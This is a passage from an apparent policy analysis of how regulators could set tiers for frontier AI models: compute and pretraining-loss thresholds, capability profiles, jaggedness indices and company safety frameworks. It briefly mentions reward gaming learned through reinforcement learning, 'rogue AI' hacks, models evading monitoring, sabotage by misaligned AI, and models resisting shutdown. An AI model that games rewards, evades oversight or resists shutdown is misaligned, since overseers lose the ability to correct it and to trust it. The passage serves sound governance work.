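According to IT之家, he gave the Hugging Face hack as an example of an incident that fell outside the rules because they relied on the higher line, 10²⁶, alone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reported that SB 53 did not cover it. But SB 53 may not have covered the hack for another reason, such as how it defines a reportable incident, and Anthropic cannot have checked the compute of OpenAI's models itself. The hack is much stronger evidence that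 SB 53 has a gap than that the compute line caused it. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked California to strengthen it.

A compute threshold for single training runs also covers only a small part of a large developer's computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of the money presumably goes to serving customers, but some pays for experiments that produce better algorithms, and the compute used in those experiments isn't counted in a finished model's training total.

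Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit all the compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities, however the company divides it among training runs. They exclude some work on safety and products, and in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. This deals with the problem of small runs, but it produces a total for each company, not each model. A regulator could use that total to set a developer's duties, as California uses revenue, but not to decide which of the developer's models to test.

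Lower compute needs are a bigger problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters than for a national tier, because a national regulator can also require a known developer to test its models. backslashN worries that developers could soon train dangerous models, or already can, on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need.

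### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss reflects some of the progress that training compute doesn't. If a developer uses a better algorithm to train a better text predictor with the same compute, loss falls.

To calculate it, researchers give a model some text that it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model might give "chocolate" a probability of 5% or 50%, and a higher probability means a lower loss. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

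loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where ln is the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

If the probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.39, and their average is 1.00. The perplexity is about 2.7, so the model's uncertainty is about the same as that of a random choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

A trigger based on loss skips the first imperfect link in the chain described in the first section, from compute to prediction to capability to risk. With the invented correlation of 0.9 for each link, loss would correlate with risk at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for compute. Studies of small research models also tend to find that loss predicts task performance more reliably than compute or model size does. But those studies mostly compare models straight after pretraining, and the models people use have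 had a great deal of further training.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Pachocki chooses loss for a theoretical reason. Predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. He thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to do this on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. If he is right, loss measures the intelligence that all of a model's skills draw on.

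Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

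These numbers are, in a sense, close together. A loss of 0.99 means that the model assigns the correct token a geometric average probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. All the progress from the first ChatGPT to models that produce new mathematics lies within those ten percentage points. A legal limit on loss would therefore have to be precise to the second or third decimal place.

It would also be hard to know in advance which abilities a model at a given limit would have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Drafters can see in hindsight that 0.76 was an important level for mathematics, but nobody has published a corresponding figure for cyberattack or biology.

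Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the measure on 30 November and called it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They didn't say where to set that limit, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

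The comparison with IQ makes loss seem like a broader measure than it is. Psychologists estimate IQ from a varied set of tasks, whereas OpenAI's loss comes from one task, predicting the next token, on one kind of text. The loss might still correlate with performance on all other tasks, but that needs to be shown.

A limit is also much more restrictive than a duty to report, because it stops a developer from going further. Under Heim and Koessler's rule that crude proxies should trigger only light duties, regulators could reasonably use loss to choose which models need closer scrutiny long before they could use it to choose which models to prohibit.

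### Seven times faster since February

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904. Going from there to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one. A disagreement of 0.01 used to amount to five and a half months of progress and now amounts to about three weeks. Developers could easily pass a limit written into a statute before the statute took effect.

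The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain, since only a few of the 13 models came out after the break. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of text for the test.

The slow years before the break are a bigger problem for loss as a trigger than the fast months after it. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in those years, and Mowshowitz concludes that almost all the company's progress came from training done after pretraining. A regulator who tracked only loss would have seen very little change.

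### How a limit on loss could go wrong

Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it does not reflect reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, adds that the make-up of the training and the format of the evaluation can both change the measured loss.

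A small change in how text is cut into tokens can move a model's loss across the threshold. Suppose the tier covers models with a loss below 0.89, and a model has a loss of 0.876, the figure for GPT-4.5. The developer switches to a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that divides the same text into 2% fewer pieces. The total loss over the text stays the same, but it is now divided by fewer tokens, so the average rises to 0.876 / 0.98, or 0.894, and the model falls outside the tier even though it predicts the text as well as before.

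The same thing can happen by accident. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A drafter can prevent this kind of error by requiring loss per character, which doesn't depend on how a developer splits the text into tokens.

Changing the training data is harder to prevent. If the test consists of code, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining, accept slightly worse predictions, and later teach the model to program through reinforcement learning. Raising the loss from 0.876 to 0.89 only requires lowering the typical probability of the correct token from 41.6% to 41.1%. Developers normally try to look strong on benchmarks, so regulators have learned to suspect inflated scores. A tier gives developers a reason to look weak, and regulators would have to look for deliberately poor scores instead.

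Loss figures from honest developers can also mean different things. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data and the tokenizer determined how a model's loss on one set of text related to its loss on other text and on practical tasks, while the model's size mattered much less. Two companies with different training data could therefore have models with the same loss on one set of text but different results on other text and tasks. At present, each developer tests its models on its own code, so the companies' figures don't even come from the same text. Kaplan accepts comparisons of how steeply the companies' loss curves fall, but not of their levels.

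Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who may not lower their loss any further can still do as much reinforcement learning as they like. "That may be a more dangerous path", he writes, as quoted by The Rupture Brief. The danger is presumably that reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well, so the model can learn to get the score without doing what its developer intended. A limit on loss alone would then slow the safer stage of training and speed up the riskier one. This objection is stronger if the limit triggers a halt than if it triggers a report, because a developer might rearrange its research to avoid a halt but would hardly do so to avoid filing a report.

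### Four OpenAI models and a limit at 0.89

Kaplan's data also show how badly loss can rank models. oaoage lists four OpenAI models with their approximate losses and their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The last column shows which of them would fall in a tier for models with a loss below 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | In the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
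| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit covers GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because it had much more reinforcement learning and learned to reason at length before answering.

No other loss limit does better. Suppose the tier is meant for models that score at least 140 on the index, which are o1 and o3. A limit at 0.903 adds o3 but still leaves out o1 and includes GPT-4.5. To include o1, the legislature would have to raise the limit above 0.904, which would put all four models in the tier, even GPT-4o, the weakest. Across the four, the correlation between loss and index score is 0.08, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction, since a stronger model should have a lower loss.

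Anthropic's own models follow a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, and four models cannot establish how loss and capability relate in general. Anthropic's index may also exaggerate the gains from reinforcement learning, if Todd is right that it leans towards coding and agentic tasks. From GPT-3.5 to the newest models, lower loss clearly goes with greater ability, and Raschka is fascinated by how well the curve still matches people's impressions of the models. But the correlation breaks down among models with similar losses, which are the ones a frontier tier has to separate. Correlations between benchmarks weaken in much the same way among models of similar strength.

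### Overall strength and particular skills

Ranking the four models by pretraining loss puts them in the wrong order of overall strength. A capability index would correct this, since it puts o3 above GPT-4.5. But neither the index nor a loss measure that tracked overall strength perfectly would show whether o3's strength lies in mathematics, cyberattack or biology.

If loss tracked average ability perfectly, the imaginary models A, B and C from the first section would all have the same loss, and no limit on loss could single out B, the one that is strong at cyberattack and biology. Accounting for reinforcement learning, fixing the tokenizer and preventing all manipulation would not help, because the loss would still contain no information about B's particular skills.

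Loss is an average over whatever text the testers choose. If half the text is code and half is biology, a model with losses of 0.8 on code and 1.0 on biology has an overall loss of 0.9, and so does a model with the figures reversed. OpenAI's test uses only code, so it would not measure a model's loss on biology. A developer that removed dangerous biological texts from its training data and one that added more of them could report the same figure.

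Testers could report loss separately for each kind of text, which takes little effort and would reveal some of these differences. The results would be a useful clue to what a model knows. But a model that knows the literature on a virus may still be unable to help someone produce it, and reinforcement learning can change that ability without changing what the model knows.

Compute also has both weaknesses. It is an unreliable measure of overall strength when one developer trains more efficiently than another, and it doesn't show what a model learned. A drafter can respond to the first weakness by looking for a better general measure, but if the law is about a particular skill, someone has to test that skill.

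### Loss as one measure among several

Despite these problems, loss can still be useful to a regulator. Pachocki's limits already allow for other measurements alongside loss, and Mowshowitz, who thinks loss misses at least half the picture, still wants every developer to publish it. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls loss a natural metric to track and build limits on. Another METR employee, speaking personally, doubts loss is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency.

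The main advantage of pretraining loss is that the developer knows it when pretraining ends, before doing most of the reinforcement learning. An unexpectedly large fall in loss would be a good reason to prepare stricter tests and tighter security before that stage begins. Loss also remains useful for comparing models as they improve, because a model can nearly always predict text a little better. A benchmark can stop being useful once the leading models reach its top scores, as they did with Cybench.

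Other measures are also under discussion. oaoage reports that Kaplan would combine an index of overall capability with measures of how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. These measures would help a regulator judge how fast a developer is moving and how much control it has, but they don't replace tests of what a particular model can do.

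Anyone drafting a loss-based rule now would do best to compare each developer's new models with its earlier ones. The rule could require a developer to notify the regulator when a new model's loss is, say, 0.03 below that of the developer's last assessed model. An outside body would hold the test text, so that nobody could train on it, and would calculate the loss per character under fixed conditions. At the rate loss has fallen since February, this threshold would trigger a notification about every ten weeks, compared with about every 16 months at the earlier rate. The rule would also need a separate trigger for large amounts of reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 would probably not have triggered a notification based on loss.

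## Measuring a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses

A sharp fall in pretraining loss can show a regulator that a new model needs testing, but finding out what the model is good at still requires a capability profile. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a method for producing this profile, along with the jaggedness index, a single number that measures how uneven the profile is. The profile is a good basis for assigning a model to a tier, though the index would be a poor trigger for doing so.

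### Choosing the skills and the people

The method starts with a list of skills, and Morris and colleagues consider three kinds:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Theories like Cattell-Horn-Carroll supply ten to twenty of them, few enough to take in at a glance. But a model that passes tests of these abilities may still fail at the practical work they support in people, and a list designed for people may leave out skills that people lack.
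- Practical skills, such as coding and writing. These are easier to interpret, but a full list is unwieldy. The American O*NET database has 232 work activities and the EU's ESCO has about 14,000 skills, and there is no principled way to pick a few.
- Deployed impacts, meaning the tasks for which people actually use a model. Such a list lags behind events, so it would show a new kind of attack only after somebody had carried one out.

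Cyberattacks and biological weapons each draw on several cognitive abilities, so a tier for models that could help with them needs a list of practical skills rather than abilities. Labour statistics describe only lawful jobs, so the drafter has to add the dangerous skills to any list taken from them.

The tester then chooses whom to compare the model with, usually a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The Gemini example from the first section mixes the two. People qualify for the AIME by doing well in an earlier competition, but the visual puzzles had no entry requirement. Most adults would solve hardly any AIME problems, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored far above 1.99 in mathematics if it had been compared with adults in general.

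### From test scores to a jaggedness index

The z-scores from the first section can become enormous when a model far outdoes people, and the formula breaks down if nobody can do the task at all, because the human standard deviation is then zero. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C, for example 3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

A score of 7 becomes 3, and a score of −5 becomes −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

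J = √( [(z′₁ − m)² + (z′₂ − m)² + … + (z′ₙ − m)²] / n )

Here n is the number of skills and m is the mean of the clipped scores. J can't exceed C, and it is 0 if the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at every skill.

With only two tests, J is half the gap between a model's two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results of 1.99 and −1.02 give it a J of 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's results of 2.29 and 0.47 give it a J of 0.91. Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tests are too few to show how uneven either model is.

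In this example, J can also fall because models approach the maximum score on a test. The AIME has 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score is 2.50, and a perfect score on the visual puzzles is worth 1.57. Any model that gets everything right on both will have a J of 0.47, even if its real lead in mathematics is huge. Gemini 3 Pro already averaged 14.25 out of 15. Some of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may have happened because the AIME had no harder questions.

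Changing the baseline also changes the index. Suppose comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary adults raised its mathematics score above 3, so that the score was clipped to 3. J would then be (3 + 1.02) / 2, or 2.01, which would make the model look a third more jagged even though its answers had not changed.

### Why the index cannot serve as a trigger

The table applies the formula to the imaginary models A, B and C and adds a fourth, D, which is exceptional at everything. Each column covers two skills, and each model has one score for both.

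| Model | Cyberattack and biology | Visual reasoning and planning | Average | Jaggedness index | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

B's scores all lie 2 away from its average of 1, so its index is √4, or 2. The same is true of C. The formula doesn't use the names of the skills, so it can't distinguish a spike in cyberattack from a spike in visual reasoning. A trigger at a J of 1.5 would capture C needlessly and miss D, which matches B in the two feared skills and has none of B's weaknesses.

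Because of clipping, B's index would stay at 2 even if its scores at cyberattack and biology rose from 3 to 6. Morris and colleagues mention a measure based on medians that is less sensitive to outliers, but a regulator may be looking for outliers. If a model scores 0 on three skills and 3 on cyberattack, its median score is 0 and the median distance of its scores from that median is also 0, so it would count as perfectly smooth on a median-based index.

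None of this is a problem for the unclipped profile, which contains everything the index leaves out. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the single value loses detail, and they want further research on how such measures relate to real risks.

### The floor and the spikes

Developers' safety policies mostly look for spikes in particular dangerous skills. Morris and colleagues would also track the floor, the general level a model reaches across all its skills. They think specialised skills develop more easily on top of broad ability, so dangerous spikes become more likely as the general level rises. They also warn against tracking the floor alone, since a spike could then take everyone by surprise.

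The link between floor and spikes is plausible, but so far they have offered no data to support it and no formula for the floor. The obvious candidate is the lowest score in the profile, but that depends heavily on which skills are on the list. Adding a skill can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a tester who searches hard enough for something a model does badly will always find a low floor.

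In the table, the lowest and highest scores together separate all the models except B and C. To tell those two apart, the regulator has to know which skill each model scores highest on. No summary of the profile shows whether B's weak planning would limit the harm it could do.

### Other ways to draw a profile

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms at each faculty. Percentages are easy to read, but they hide differences at the top, since scores of 3 and 6 standard deviations above the average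 both beat practically everybody. The baseline also suits general ability better than danger, because a model could know more biology than 99% of adults and still be no help to a trained biologist.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that several faculties, including attention and learning, lack good tests. They also list three sources of uncertainty that any profile should report: poor or repetitive tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended faculty, and randomness in the model's answers.

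The best-known ten-part list of abilities comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025). The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and models are compared with a well-educated adult, with each ability worth 10% of the total score. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and the list leaves out the six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. Leaving them out is reasonable for software, but it affects the score a great deal. A chatbot that averages 60% on the ten abilities and scores zero on the other six would average 37.5% on all sixteen.

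Equal weights cause trouble too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with no long-term memory at all would lose only 10 points out of 100, and that many models were in about that position. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with one that has an adjustable exponent, p:

score = [ (x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

The generalised mean with exponent p is the ordinary average at p = 1, and lower values of p penalise weak abilities more. A model with nine abilities at 90 and one at 10 scores 82 at p = 1 and 50 at p = −1.

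That penalty makes sense for judging whether a system is generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly interprets the ten-part definition as requiring parity across the whole profile, which the systems tested in 2025 did not reach. For a tier based on danger, the penalty works in the wrong direction, because it lowers a specialist's score and makes it more likely to fall below the cut-off. A system with one ability at 90 and nine at 10 scores 18 at p = 1, 11 at p = −1 and 71 at p = 10. A drafter who must combine several dangerous skills into one number should use an average with a high p, or simply the highest single skill score.

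*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures models without the human baseline, by rating the tasks first and then the models. Its 18 rubrics cover areas such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this method, had GPT-4o rate each test question from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability it requires. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the highest level of demand it can meet. For example, if a question requires level 4 in natural science and level 2 in reasoning, a model at level 3 in natural science and level 5 in reasoning will probably fail it, and the profile shows that the model lacks the knowledge.

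Such levels could be useful in a statute because they don't change when a new model comes out or different people take the test. Zhou and colleagues also used them to predict models' results on questions and benchmarks that they had held back. The method's weak point is the rating, because if the rater misjudges what a laboratory task demands, every model's predicted result on that task will be wrong. The general scales would also need additions for skills like evading detection on a computer network.

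METR's time horizon becomes a profile if evaluators calculate it separately for each domain. A model with a horizon of 16 hours in software and 15 minutes in planning laboratory work would have a 64-fold gap, or six doublings. The unit means the same thing in every domain, and it has no ceiling as long as someone can supply longer tasks. But the time a task takes people reflects only one kind of difficulty. METR's tasks have also been rather tidy. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that METR's original tasks averaged about 3.7 on METR's own scale of 16 features that make real work messy, and gives its own AI research tasks 7.5.

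### The same model under different conditions

Even when the skills and the baseline are fixed, a model's profile depends on the test conditions. In Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of elementary questions, Kelly and colleagues varied how long models reasoned before answering. At high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was consistently right on 97.5% of the mathematical and algorithmic question sets and 69.9% of the visual ones. At low effort, those figures fell to 55.1% and 66.8%, so what had been its strongest area was now weaker than its vision. A rule should therefore specify the effort setting, and for dangerous skills the highest one is the safest choice.

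The software around the model matters as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software, according to the trade magazine R&D World, and 99.9% with an OpenAI program that let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

Refusals further complicate the measurement. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency by 4.4 percentage points. Jaffe and Sherburn treat a refusal as missing data, and left out the one task that Opus 5.5 refused. Treating refusals as missing data is better for assigning a tier, because a model that refuses to help with a virus may still be able to help, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal.

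Developers' own figures can also change after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had lowered the model's reported rate of made-up answers from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI also lowered the previous model's figure, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Rules that based a tier on such a figure would need to specify which version counts.

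### How uneven the models of late 2026 are

In Humanity's First Exam, the five best models averaged about 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time. The table shows this score by question type for a few of the 18 models.

| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
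| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |

Visual errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or a miscount. The five best models tended to fail the same questions repeatedly and get the others right every time. Their average single-try score was 96.9%, so if their errors had been random, they would have gotten all sixteen answers in a set right only about 60% of the time (0.969¹⁶ ≈ 0.60). They did so 86% of the time.

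People and models had opposite difficulties. The volunteers were most accurate on the visual questions (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical ones (76%), while the models scored 83% on the visual questions and 98% on the mathematical ones. Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. This is good evidence of jaggedness in the strict sense used by Morris and colleagues, a pattern of strengths that differs from the human one.

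The benchmark is weaker evidence that the best models fall short of people. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the top models' score for a single try. Nobody measured whether people would be right sixteen times in a row. Kelly and colleagues also included a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it, so the benchmark can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

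AI research is just as uneven, although a profile might list it as one skill. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. On eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data, a model proposed experiments and a separate, fixed AI agent carried them out. Twenty-four human experts did the same under the same limits. A model that reaches the expert's final score with half the computation has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each task, and it cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

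The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the multipliers for single tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in 540 submissions by models, or in the experts' submissions. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

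Models do much worse when there is no quick way to check the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agentic work.

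The gap may be smaller than it looks. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure also reflects favorable conditions. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that researchers beat chance only after discussing the proposals in pairs, and only when they felt strongly confident. The models had no such discussion. Still, AI agents did much better on well-defined safety problems in an experiment at Anthropic, where they developed better remedies for ten measurable failures in models than 28 experienced researchers did.

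A tier for models that can speed up AI research would therefore need at least two entries in the profile, one for problems with a clear score and one for problems that call for judgement. A single combined figure would depend mostly on how many tests of each kind the tester included.

### Whether profiles are becoming smoother

Models are improving quickly in some of their weak areas. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every frontier model scored below 1%. Its makers expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it learned to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra has matched and passed people on that measure. On the elementary questions, the gap between the best and worst columns of the table also shrank, from 51 points to 21 between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and from 19 to 9 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But scores that approach 100% have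 to converge, so these gaps would have narrowed even if the models' strongest skills were pulling further ahead.

Some skills probably are improving faster than others. The compute multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn measured has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while nearly all the models in *TASTE* scored within the range of chance, regardless of when they were released. Dangerous skills don't always advance together either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. GPT-6.2 Astra was already highly capable in biology, so the two findings don't prove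 that its profile became more uneven. But a regulator who inferred its progress in biology from its progress in hacking would have been wrong.

Morris and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes profiles more jagged, and that more or different pretraining data may smooth them. Developers are currently working hard on both. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

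The evidence suggests that models are probably losing their odd failures at easy tasks while their best skills keep growing, at different speeds. Much of this change would lower the jaggedness index, making the models look smoother. If model B's visual reasoning and planning scores rose from −1 to 1, and its cyberattack and biology scores stayed at 3, its index would halve from 2 to 1. Model B would keep all its dangerous skills and need less human help to use them.

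## Setting thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities

Neither an average nor a measure of unevenness shows how strong a model is at the particular skills a legislature fears, so a drafter can instead set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. Model B, the imaginary model that is strong at cyberattack and biology, could not then avoid regulation by being poor at planning.

AI companies have set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities since 2023, mostly voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers and lists such thresholds among the elements they share. California law now requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

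### Four frameworks compared

Three company frameworks are especially influential: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The EU's public counterpart is the safety and security chapter of its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Providers of models in the AI Act's systemic-risk class can sign the Code to help show they meet their legal duties.

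| Framework | Harms covered | Example of a threshold | What decides it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a catastrophic weapon | Evaluations and expert judgement; the chief executive and a safety officer approve the conclusions | Filters on the model's use, vetting of exempted users, rewards for finding weaknesses, tighter security |
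| OpenAI, version 2 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "Critical" cyber: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | OpenAI's own tests and expert assessments | Stronger safeguards, including during development |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, misalignment and AI research | People could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially where the stakes are high | Early-warning tests, including studies with human participants | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and safety and security measures |
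| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation | Each provider writes its own | Up-to-date evaluations, normally with outside evaluators | The provider must reduce an unacceptable risk or keep the model off the market |

The Code leaves the most for providers to decide. It names four harms, but each provider must define its own measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The Code calls these levels "systemic risk tiers", although they sort capabilities rather than models. Two providers that sign the Code could therefore set very different thresholds for cyberattack capabilities.

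Google added a threshold for manipulation in the 2025 version of its framework. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), depends on "identified high stakes contexts", so someone must first decide which contexts qualify. Google applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it also added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

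Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differ by who is using the model. The lower one concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known kind of weapon. The higher one concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new kind. A model crosses the higher threshold if the team could use it in place of a specialist whose expertise perhaps a few hundred people in the world share. A model with uneven capabilities might cross either threshold without crossing the other. One that explains textbook methods well could help beginners a great deal but be useless to the team, while one that solves research problems but skips the basics could help the team a great deal but be useless to beginners.

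Crossing a threshold commits a company to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry and promises to follow only under certain conditions, such as having a clear lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a fair argument against relying on voluntary promises, and also an argument for a law that binds all developers.

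The document with legal force may also differ from a company's best-known framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU Code. It only partly overlaps with the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also uses separate documents where a statute goes further than its policy. A regulator who wants to enforce a company's threshold should check that the threshold appears in the document the law refers to.

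### A general index inside a specific threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on a general score. Models cross it if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities in aggregate start improving twice as fast, with automation a plausible cause of much of the speedup. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

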